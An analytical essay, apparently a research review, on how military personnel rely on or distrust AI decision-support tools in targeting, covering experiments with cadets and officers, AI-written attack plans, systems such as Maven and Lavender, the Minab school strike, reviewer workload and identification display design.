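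The paper describes selecting only rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. The reported total for the easier rounds is 516, close to the 524 or so we would expect if every round with AI advice were included, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine.

True aversion would be the share of rounds in which people kept a wrong answer after correct advice contradicted it. To calculate it, we need to know how often their first answers in these rounds were right, which the paper doesn't report. The next table shows how much the result depends on that rate, again assuming that half the advice was correct.

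| If first answers were right | Cadets who rejected correct, contradicting advice | Civilians who did so |
|---|---|---|
| 65% of the time | 68% | 72% |
| 75% of the time | 55% | 61% |
| 85% of the time | 25% | 35% |

The paper's nearly identical figures for cadets and civilians could hide a large difference in the cadets' favour. If the cadets were right 85% of the time and the civilians 65%, the cadets would have rejected 25% of such advice and the civilians 72%. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but a more basic problem is that much of what they counted was probably agreement.

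### Strikes proposed by people and by software

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran the largest of these experimental studies on military personnel, and the one closest to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to their paper *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assessed proposed strikes based on intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

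Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, describes the evidence of algorithm aversion as "strong". Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the gap, which a commander would need to know to judge how much it matters.

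The experiments compare two sources of intelligence, which limits what they can show about over-reliance or under-reliance. If human analysts are more accurate than the AI, participants were right to approve more of the strikes the analysts proposed. Participants could also rely too much on both sources. Suppose only half of a set of proposed strikes were justified, and officers approved 80% when the source was human and 70% when it was an AI. They would favor the human source but still approve many unjustified strikes proposed by the AI.

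The gap could be larger at high collateral damage even if danger doesn't make people more suspicious of machines. For example, an officer might believe that human intelligence is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. An officer who wants to be 70% sure before approving a strike with little risk to civilians would accept either source, but one who wants to be 85% sure when a strike may kill many civilians would accept only human intelligence. The officer's opinion of the AI is the same in both cases, but it affects only the second decision.

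According to Shereshevsky's summary, the gap closed entirely when participants had more detailed information about the basis for the recommendation, though the abstract says only that these explanations reduced aversion. The abstract also says they led to "more thoughtful evaluations". They may have, but higher approval is weak evidence of that. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, extra information made people more willing to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. To test whether explanations improve judgement or just make people easier to persuade, researchers would need to include some clearly mistaken AI proposals and see whether the extra information helps people reject them.

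Some of the variation in approval seems to have had little to do with the quality of the intelligence. A commenter on Schneier's post, describing the paper's tables, reports that men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy were more likely to approve strikes.

### Labels that made no detectable difference

In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran an experiment in which 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched video of a possible attacker and decided whether to shoot (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away. In each of 12 clips, which lasted about 20 seconds, an unknown person appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The trainees'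 orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Some clips had boxes and labels like those AI object-recognition software produces. Some of the labels were wrong, and the researchers had warned the trainees that this could happen. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees trusted their own eyes and gave the labels little weight.

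The experiment was too small to rule out effects that would matter in war. The researchers split the results into four analyses, and even the most precise is consistent with a wide range of effects. A rough calculation from its standard errors, assuming that each kind of label appeared equally often, suggests that trainees with wrong labels made the correct decision about 67% of the time. With correct labels, the true rate could plausibly be between 53% and 82%. The analysis had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if correct labels raised the rate from 67% to about 85%. If the true effect were eight percentage points, roughly the rate at which wrong advice misled the West Point cadets, the analysis would have missed it about five times in six, so the Australian result is compatible with the American one.

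The same analysis suggests that the trainees could have benefited from help. If the estimates come from a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle but only about 29% when the person carried a camera, meaning they shot most of the people with cameras. If trainees mistook cameras for rifles and ignored labels that would have corrected them, this was serious under-reliance. But they may have recognised the camera and shot for another reason, such as the way the person approached. A label that names an object doesn't show whether the person carrying it has hostile intent. In the other series of clips, trainees were right about 95% of the time, so the labels could do little to improve their decisions.

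### What senior officers say they would trust

Some of the evidence measures how much personnel say they trust AI, which is weaker evidence of how much they rely on it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe hypothetical options, vary several features at random and estimate how much each one affects people's answers. The options were uses of AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad.

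Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when a human kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed mission success against harm to soldiers and civilians. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

The survey experiment does show that senior officers have conditions for trusting AI, at least when a survey sets those conditions out clearly. But it didn't give them recommendations that could turn out to be wrong. An officer may sincerely say that human control matters and still approve a bad target late in a long shift. The West Point results are a small example of how attitudes and behaviour can differ. The cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on a general index of trust in AI, yet they followed its wrong advice less than half as often.

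Lushenko thinks his findings probably also apply to battlefield decisions, partly because senior officers are responsible for connecting tactics to strategy. That seems plausible for the rules these officers would write, but it is less convincing for the junior personnel who would review targets under those rules.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments that recorded decisions asked different questions, which explains much of the apparent disagreement.

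| | West Point cadets | Israeli personnel | Australian trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Is the aircraft friendly or enemy? | Should the strike go ahead? | Shoot or hold fire? |
| **Main comparison** | Right and wrong advice | AI and human intelligence | Correct, wrong and missing labels |
| **Evidence to check** | The aircraft's visible features | Information supplied with the proposal | Video of the person |
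| **Result** | Wrong AI advice changed about 8% of answers | Less willing to approve AI-sourced strikes | No detectable effect |

The best explanation for low reliance in the West Point and Australian experiments may be that people could look for themselves. In the easier aircraft rounds, a careful cadet could spot wrong advice by comparing the picture with a guide, and the Australians could watch the person on the screen. The Israeli participants could not inspect the target directly and had to depend on a source, so it mattered more to them which source it was. This may explain why they preferred people to software while the cadets treated the two alike. It would also explain why the preference faded when participants could see more of the underlying information. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same people the same decision with and without a way to check.

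The studies also differed in their stakes. Mislabelling a picture of an aircraft in a survey feels much less serious than approving a strike that will kill civilians, even when both are imaginary. The Israeli experiments varied collateral damage directly, so they provide the strongest evidence that stakes affect how people treat AI advice. Shereshevsky notes that this fits earlier research, in which people were often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks were high.

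Participants' reliance on the AI probably also depended on what they knew about its errors. The Australians learned at the start that labels might be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. Because everyone received the warning, the experiment cannot show what effect the warning had. The cadets' response to descriptions of testing is better evidence, since the researchers varied the descriptions at random.

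There is much less evidence about time pressure. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, allowed less time, and always came last, so any of these differences might explain the increase. The Australians could watch each clip for about 20 seconds, which is a long time in some kinds of combat but very short for reviewing a planned strike.

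### Do the results apply to combat?

These experiments are worth taking seriously partly because the researchers could vary the advice while keeping everything else the same, which no accident investigator can do. The participants were also closer to the real users than the students in older studies were. West Point cadets will command soldiers within a few years, and the Israeli participants were military personnel using a copy of a real system.

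The earlier survey's defence of using civilians is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn argued that there was no reason to expect the public to identify aircraft differently from the relatively junior personnel who would do it in practice. But in the West Point comparison, cadets made far fewer of the errors the researchers cared about, which suggests that there was a reason to expect a difference.

If people deferred to machines as automatically as some critics claim, they should do so in a simple survey too. Laboratory experiments can reveal over-reliance, as when students in the experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues followed 27% of an aid's wrong outputs. The low rate among cadets is therefore informative, at least about advice that people have the time and evidence to check.

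Combat could differ from the cadets' study in several ways, and the most important may be experience with the aid. The cadets made ten decisions with an adviser that was wrong half the time. A military unit might use a system for months and find that it is almost always right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who carefully checks the first ten recommendations may be much less careful by the thousandth, especially after finding almost no errors.

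Speed could make personnel more likely to accept AI recommendations too readily. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that targeting with current AI systems may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). The warning deserves to be taken seriously, but reports of quick approvals are hard to interpret. For example, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that early accounts of Israeli officers approving targets from the Lavender system within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

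An army can build over-reliance into its procedures. If orders tell staff to accept any target above a certain confidence score, they may approve bad targets even when they privately doubt the software. A survey of individual judgement would miss this over-reliance. The Patriot crews of 2003 are a partial precedent, since the Army had trained them to trust the system.

The experiments also gave participants a recommendation and asked what they thought of it. In practice, software may already have filtered the possibilities a commander sees. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a commander facing a screen full of buildings and heat signatures while aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The AI highlights one building, and the commander then considers only whether to strike it. A commander could reject half of such recommendations and still never consider a better option or notice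 a threat the software had missed. These are omission errors, and the West Point experiment could not measure them because participants never had a chance to revise an answer without advice.

Imaginary stakes may bias the results in the other direction. Participants' decisions could not kill real civilians, and real responsibility might make people more cautious than they were in a survey. It could also make them more willing to shoot if they believed that hesitating would get their comrades killed. The Israeli finding about collateral damage suggests that concern for civilians makes people more cautious towards AI, but it doesn't show whether that concern would outweigh fear for comrades in combat.

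On balance, the experiments are good evidence that military personnel will not inevitably approve whatever an AI recommends. They are much weaker evidence that human review will work after months of routine use, because fatigue, workload and a long run of correct recommendations would probably make people check less.

Even a sceptical reviewer may approve far more strikes with AI than without it. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Commanders who approved 90% of the targets from the human-led process would authorise 90 strikes, while commanders who distrusted the AI and approved only 10% of its targets would still authorise about 1,800. In his view, armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find and attack every lawful target, and he worries that AI removes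 this limit even when every recommendation is correct.

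## How does trust work when the aid proposes an attack plan?

An attack plan is harder to check than an identity label because it contains many claims, some of them predictions. Suppose software proposes that a jet now protecting troops nearby approach the helicopter in the clearing from the south and drop a small guided bomb on it in 12 minutes. An officer reviewing this plan has to check more than the helicopter's identity.

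### The stages a machine can take over

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that automation can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all. An IFF interrogator gathers information, and software that classifies the helicopter as an enemy transport analyses it. The proposal to send the jet belongs to the third stage, choosing an action. A Patriot battery in automatic mode also carries out the action, because it launches without waiting for approval.

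Maven is involved in all four stages. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and that users can order a strike from the same screen that shows the detections and ranks the strike assets. A person still chooses, but from a ranking that depends on the two earlier stages. If an out-of-date record gets in at the first stage, the result can be a terrible plan even when every later stage works as designed.

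### Facts, forecasts and priorities

Some parts of the helicopter plan are facts, such as the helicopter's identity and the jet's remaining fuel. The officer can check these with another sensor or by calling the pilot. Other parts are forecasts, such as that the helicopter will still be there in 12 minutes and that no civilians will have walked into the clearing. The officer can't verify these in advance and can only check how often similar forecasts have come true.

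The plan also depends on judgments about priorities: that destroying this helicopter is worth taking the jet away from the troops, and that the risk to bystanders is acceptable. Somebody made those judgments, perhaps months earlier and for a different kind of battle. They are matters of value, so they aren't correct or incorrect in the way that identifying a target as "friend" is. An officer who would disagree with them may not know they are in the plan.

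An officer who reviews a proposed attack plan item by item and finds each one convincing can easily become too confident in the whole plan, because small doubts about each item can add up. If a plan depends on ten things and each has an independent 97% chance of being right, all ten will be right in only about 74% of plans. Real plans don't follow this arithmetic exactly, since errors often share a cause and some are harmless.

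Rejecting a plan also achieves less than rejecting a label. When there are only two labels, rejecting the wrong one leaves the operator with the right one, but an officer who rejects a bad plan still needs another, and the helicopter may leave before anyone can write it. Approving a mediocre plan can therefore be sensible, and it isn't automation bias if the officer has looked at the plan and knows that it is mediocre.

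### Status or recommendation

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, compared two kinds of aid in a simulated air-defence task. One reported what an aircraft was (its status), and the other recommended what to do about it. When the aids were wrong, performance suffered more among people who received only recommendations than among people who received only status.

This has at least two possible explanations. People with a status report have to work out the action for themselves, and they may notice contrary evidence while doing it. Alternatively, a wrong status may often do no harm. If an aid mistakes an enemy transport for an enemy gunship, the best response may be the same, whereas anyone who follows a wrong recommendation takes a wrong action. If the second explanation is right, people with status reports might be checking no more carefully than anyone else.

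Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied a task much closer to attack planning in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Their 18 participants picked out the most dangerous enemy target and chose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the aid only showed relevant information, such as the distances between units. Three others recommended pairings of units and targets, as a full ranked list, a short list of the best options or a single best choice. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

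When the aids were right, participants decided faster than without help. At 80% reliability, errors by any of the three aids that made recommendations reduced accuracy more than errors by the one that supplied only information. Offering a list of options therefore didn't remove the problem that a single recommendation creates. At 60% reliability, wrong information and wrong recommendations both harmed performance. Plain information shouldn't be assumed safe, since people can also make bad decisions based on wrong distances.

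Neither experiment shows that recommendations do harm overall. An aid that is right 80% of the time gives four good recommendations for every bad one. If each good recommendation raised the chance of a correct decision by 10 percentage points compared with plain information, a bad one would have to lower it by more than 40 points to outweigh the benefit. In Rovira's task the benefit was mainly speed, which could matter a lot if the target is a helicopter about to take off and very little if it is a bridge.

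### When there is no time to plan again

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued against heavily automating decisions in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). In her view, people tend to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has given them a solution, and time pressure makes this worse. Military command also involves fast-changing constraints that the software may not account for. She therefore favoured automating repetitive work and keeping people actively involved in decisions.

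With Stephanie Guerlain, Cummings then measured how much replanning one person can handle. For *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. Although the missiles largely flew themselves, participants with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three performance measures and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to drop sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

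This is good evidence that supervising automated weapons can overload trained people, but it doesn't show how overload changes their trust. A hurried planner might accept whatever the software proposes. But people under time pressure also tend to stick to one way of solving a problem, even a poor one. Time pressure could therefore lead planners who usually accept the software's plans to over-rely on it, and lead those who usually plan by hand to ignore it when it could have saved them.

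### How the Air Force judged machine-written plans

The US Air Force has recently compared plans made by AI tools with plans made by human staff in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The military calls such a plan a course of action. In DASH-2, each course of action set out how to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons (Breaking Defense, 2025).

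| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human staff** | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable |
| **AI tools** | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tools |

By the DASH-2 figures, humans took 320 seconds per plan and the machines took 0.8 seconds, so the machines were about 400 times as fast. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all the machine plans would have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his measured account with an enthusiastic press release from a few days earlier. That release, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as humans. It also mentions one case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid, and claims that a single adjustment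 to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

The results of DASH-3 look much better. The U.S. Air Force says the best tools produced plans with "97% viability and tactical validity", accounting for risk, fuel, timing, force mix and routes. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the team saw no hallucinations (confident inventions by an AI model). Breaking Defense contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

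The gap between 97% and 48% is hard to interpret. It compares the best machine tool with typical human performance, and the best of several tools usually owes part of its lead to luck. The human figure is also surprisingly low, since it implies that trained staff wrote unworkable plans more than half the time. The problems may have been unusually hard or unfamiliar, or "viable" may have depended heavily on calculations such as fuel and timing, which computers do well. To interpret the gap, we would need to know who judged the plans, what standard they used and whether they knew which plans came from machines.

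A plan can also be viable without being good. The proposal to send the jet could meet every limit on fuel, time and distance and still be a bad idea because the troops need the jet more. Testing only for viability therefore does not show whether a competent commander would choose the plan.

The most useful data for studying trust would show how often staff noticed the 3% of machine plans that failed, and whether they noticed fewer of them after a long run of sound plans.

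### The option that isn't on the list

Talbert's commander, who considers only the building that the AI highlights, can reject a bad proposal but can't choose an option that the aid never showed. A longer list doesn't necessarily help. For the helicopter, the software might offer three combinations of aircraft and bomb, when the best choice could be to keep the drone overhead for ten minutes and see whether the people who get out are carrying rifles or stretchers. An officer could have perfectly calibrated trust in the software and still not think of that option.

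An attack-planning aid can leave out options at any stage before the decision. A friendly unit may have dropped off the network, so the software doesn't consider it. A rule may remove every asset that would take more than 15 minutes, even though the target will stay where it is. The software may rank 300 possibilities and display only the top three. Or its designers may have given it no way to represent an action such as waiting, issuing a warning or jamming a radio, so it will never propose one, however good its data are.

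When operators choose only from the options an aid lists, they can miss a better one, and records of what they accepted make this problem easy to underestimate. Suppose the best option is on the list in 85 of 100 situations. An operator who always picks the best listed option will choose the best available action 85 times. In the other 15 cases, an auditor checking the log for over-reliance will see a sensible choice among sensible options and find nothing wrong. Better judgement about the list can't raise the score above 85, so somebody has to think of options that the software did not.

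In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure of an aid that had worked correctly several times. In a simulated process-control task, some participants then received wrong advice and others received none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Participants who receive no advice can see that they have to solve the problem alone. Users of an incomplete list can't see that anything is missing, so I would expect its effects to be closer to those of wrong advice, although the experiment did not test one.

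An aid can also produce more options than a commander has time to read. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, a person would need five hours to read the solutions to one problem, so software would have to select the few a commander sees. Even a set of 300 can omit an important option, such as waiting, if every solution is a variation on an air strike.

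### What is known about Gospel, Lavender and Maven

Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems mainly nominate targets, while Maven also helps plan the attack. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. In November 2023, the Israeli military acknowledged using it and said it aimed for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. Such a match is a poor measure of whether review works, because a reviewer who copied every recommendation would match the machine perfectly.

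Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

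Part of the dispute may be about how much of the review is being timed. Twenty seconds could be a person's entire review, or a final check after other analysts had spent hours on the file. A final check that short might be reasonable if the earlier work was independent of the software, but a full review that short would be indefensible with a 10% error rate. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin doubt the early accounts of approvals within seconds, but neither their doubts nor the military's denial establishes how long reviewers took. The experiments with a replica Israeli system can't establish it either, since they didn't record a working shift in Gaza.

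According to the Arms Control Association, senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video that AI tools can do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop notes that he did not name any particular system. His assurance that people would decide does not cover how much of the evidence they examined first.

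The Washington Post reported that AI tools were helping to pick targets, plan bombing missions and assess damage, according to Defense One. Defense One also cautions against describing Anthropic's chatbot Claude as if it ran these operations, because Claude was one part of Maven. According to CSIS, an unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that large language models (the technology behind chatbots) made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that these models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Both kinds of help involve forecasts or judgements that an analyst would find hard to check quickly.

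The claim that commanders approved Maven's plans largely as the software wrote them is an inference, though. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes the system's exact use in Iran as unclear. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its supporting figures cover speed and staffing, not accuracy. To test either view, we would need to know how many proposals reviewers changed or rejected, and how many of those changes and rejections were warranted.

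### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. According to leaked findings reported by Bloomberg, Pentagon investigators identified three contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. In mid-October the Pentagon had still not released the investigators' report, and an official described the investigation as ongoing, so the published findings could differ.

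The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. Satellite images taken years before the strike showed dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. According to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military.

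Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites officials involved in the investigation, who told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company later gave Maven new functions that look for reasons to disqualify a target, and that these had already caught some anomalies.

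If the officials are right, this was an omission error. The staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound, but a missing warning is evidence of that only if the system would probably have warned them of a problem. A silent IFF display is misleading in a similar way when the interrogator is broken. In Lee and See's terms, the staff's trust lacked specificity, because they may have been right to trust Maven to combine data quickly and wrong to trust it to detect that the data were old.

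Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a different account in March, with sources blaming people and outdated information. The two accounts are more compatible than the headline suggests, because relying on software for a check it doesn't perform is a human mistake, and so is leaving a school in a database of military sites. Semafor adds that reviewers who didn't compare current satellite photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the listing.

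The public reports don't show that Maven proposed the school as a target or chose to attack it. They also don't show whether the strike would have gone ahead without the software. The false listing would still have been there, but Zee News reports that Maven helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and staff might have looked at the images during those hours. Cuts to the teams that assess the danger to civilians removed another chance to catch the error, since no member of those teams reviewed the site.

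### Twelve minutes for each proposal

Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals a day and 20 reviewers work 10 hours each. They have 200 hours in total, or 12 minutes per proposal. If the software makes 5,000 proposals a day and the staff stays the same, they have 2.4 minutes for each.

A thousand proposals a day is plausible, since CSIS reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. But the calculation doesn't describe how anyone reviewed those targets.

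The time available for judgement can shrink much faster than the average time per proposal. If it takes two minutes to open the images and records for a proposal, a reviewer with 12 minutes has 10 left to think, while a reviewer with 2.4 minutes has 24 seconds. These averages also assume 10 hours of review without a break, which nobody does. If Cummings and Guerlain's limit of 70% busy time applies here, the averages fall to 8.4 minutes and about 1.7 minutes, and the second is too short even to open the records.

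The software could also save reviewers much of that time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that rate, a reviewer with 12 minutes would have had about 22 seconds for analysis. If Maven did all the collecting, a reviewer with 2.4 minutes could spend all of it on analysis, which is more than six times as long. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection from someone with a stake in the project, but the argument is serious. It depends on reviewers using the saved time to question the proposal, and on the software having collected the right data. At Minab, the analyst's note from 2019 was reportedly in a system that the targeting database could not access.

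The next table shows how many wrong proposals get through under different policies. It assumes that 5% of proposals are wrong, that a 12-minute check catches 80% of the wrong proposals, and that a 2.4-minute check catches 30% of them. All three rates are invented.

| Policy | Wrong proposals | Caught | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 proposals, 20 reviewers, 12 minutes each | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 5,000 proposals, 20 reviewers, 2.4 minutes each | 250 | 75 | 175 |
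| 5,000 proposals, 20 reviewers, full check of a random 1,000 and automatic approval of the rest | 250 | 40 | 210 |
| 5,000 proposals, 100 reviewers, 12 minutes each | 250 | 200 | 50 |

With the same staff, five times as many proposals lead to 17.5 times as many wrong approvals, even though neither the software nor the reviewers are less competent. Hiring 80 more reviewers restores the quality of each check, but there are still five times as many wrong approvals as before the increase in proposals. Fully checking the 1,000 riskiest proposals would work better than fully checking 1,000 at random, if someone could identify the riskiest ones. The software could rank them, but it would probably miss risks it has no information about.

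Commanders could also refuse to approve anything that hasn't had a full check. The 20 reviewers would then get through 1,000 of the 5,000 proposals and let 10 wrong ones past, as before. The other 4,000 proposals, including about 3,800 sound ones, would have to wait, and some of those targets may escape or attack first. That delay may be unacceptable when missiles are already in the air. It is much easier to accept in a campaign against fixed sites, where a building that has been in the database for ten years will usually still be there tomorrow.

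## Which display and interface designs help operators rely on an aid correctly?

The best-supported design shows how reliable the aid is at that moment, right beside its answer. An officer with only two minutes to review a target also needs the right evidence to be easy to find on the screen. Explanations have a more mixed record. In some tasks they help people find errors, but in others they only make people more likely to agree with the aid. Asking operators to judge for themselves first, or to get a second check, can reduce over-reliance, but a crew under attack may not have time for either.

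### Keeping "no reply" apart from "hostile"

The Battlefield Combat Identification System, an American IFF system for ground vehicles, sensibly tells the gunner that a target is unknown when it gets no reply. According to Bryant and Smith, the gunner hears this in a voice message. When a friendly vehicle replies, the gunner sees a light in the sight and hears a voice confirm that the vehicle is friendly. The exchange takes less than a second.

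The simulated rifle device in Bryant and Smith's experiment had only a light, which turned blue for a friend and otherwise stayed dark. On a real device, an unlit light could mean that the target didn't reply, the soldier hadn't pressed the button properly, or the battery was flat. The simulated device always worked, so participants never had to tell these apart. Bryant lists confirmation that the aid has been activated among the most important display requirements for a device that soldiers operate by hand.

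An identification friend or foe (IFF) display needs at least three states: a friend replied, a query was sent but got no reply, and no working query took place. None of them should appear in red, the usual military colour for an enemy. This design adds almost no delay, but orders can remove its benefit. The crews in the Gulf in 1988 who had to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" would have gained little from a screen that separated "unknown" from "enemy".

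### Age beside the identity

In Bryant and Smith's experiment, warning people that their map of friendly positions was ten seconds old did not help, but the dots on the map still marked where friends had been ten seconds earlier. People might do better with a display that accounts for the delay, for example by replacing each dot with a circle covering everywhere the friend could have gone since the last report.

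Such a circle would have a radius of about 15 metres for a soldier who walks at 1.5 metres a second and last reported ten seconds ago. For a vehicle that moves at 10 metres a second and last reported three minutes ago, the radius would be 1.8 kilometres and the area about 10 square kilometres. A circle that large stops a gunner from treating an empty patch of map as clear of friendly forces, but the gunner can't use it to tell whether the vehicle in the sight is friendly.

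The age of the data can also help an operator predict when advice will be wrong. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes a drone search task in which an automated assistant pointed to the right place in 70% of trials. Participants could see how old the data were, how many sensors had detected the objective, or both. The assistant was wrong whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor, so someone who worked out this rule could have avoided every error.

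A day-old position is fine for a bridge but nearly worthless for a truck, so the display has to relate the age of the information to how fast that kind of target changes. It also has to show the date the site was last observed. A clerk may edit a target record this morning even though no one has looked at the site for years, and "last updated: today" would then be worse than no date. For the school at Minab, the useful date was that of the newest image supporting the listing.

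### Source and conflict

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) separates four problems that a plain "unknown" combines. The examples and responses in the table are illustrations.

| Problem | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A blurred radar signature fits both a friendly and an enemy jet | Get a better measurement |
| Ambiguity | A valid reply could belong to either of two close tracks | Query again once they separate |
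| Conflict | A data link reports a friend, but the radar signature looks hostile | Find out which source is wrong |
| Ignorance of the possibilities | The aircraft is of a type missing from the catalogue | Consider identities that aren't on the list |

A single percentage can hide which problem the operator has. Suppose the data link commits 0.8 of its belief to "friend" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, while the signature check commits 0.7 to "hostile" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. The transferable belief model combines them by multiplication:

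- friend: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- hostile: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- uncommitted: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- conflict: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

If the software discards the conflict, rescales the rest and splits the uncommitted part evenly, the screen will show a 61% chance of a friend. The evidence is quite strong on both sides, and something has gone wrong with one of the sources, but a figure of 61% makes the evidence look weak. An operator who could see the conflict might check whether the data link's report belonged to another aircraft. Few people could interpret four decimals in the middle of an attack, though, so a display might show only the word "conflict" and the names of the two sources.

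### Health, and how much to put on the screen

An equipment-health display could automate the earlier check of whether aircraft already known to be friendly are still replying. Suppose there are 12 of them and each has a 95% chance of replying. If the equipment is healthy and failures are independent, nine or fewer will reply in about 2% of checks, and seven or fewer in about one check in 5,000. With a check every minute, a warning triggered by nine or fewer replies would go off falsely about once an hour, and one triggered by seven or fewer about once in four days. The second warning is more likely to keep the crew's attention, but it would take longer to reveal a mild fault.

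The count must also ignore old replies like those that stayed on the Gettysburg's screens, or a faulty system may look healthy.

A display has limited space for all this information. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compared two ways of showing how uncertain an AI system was about the identity of targets on a military map. One printed the probabilities in a label next to each target, and the other showed a dot that revealed them only when the user hovered over it. The labels gave users better awareness of the situation than the dots did, partly because users didn't have to search for the probabilities.

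The sample was small, and the simulation paused at decision points to test what users knew, so the study provides little evidence about crowded screens that keep moving. Two hundred tracks, each with an identity, an age, a source and a health warning, would probably be unreadable. A reasonable compromise is to show the full label only on tracks that someone may soon attack.

### Reliability as part of the answer

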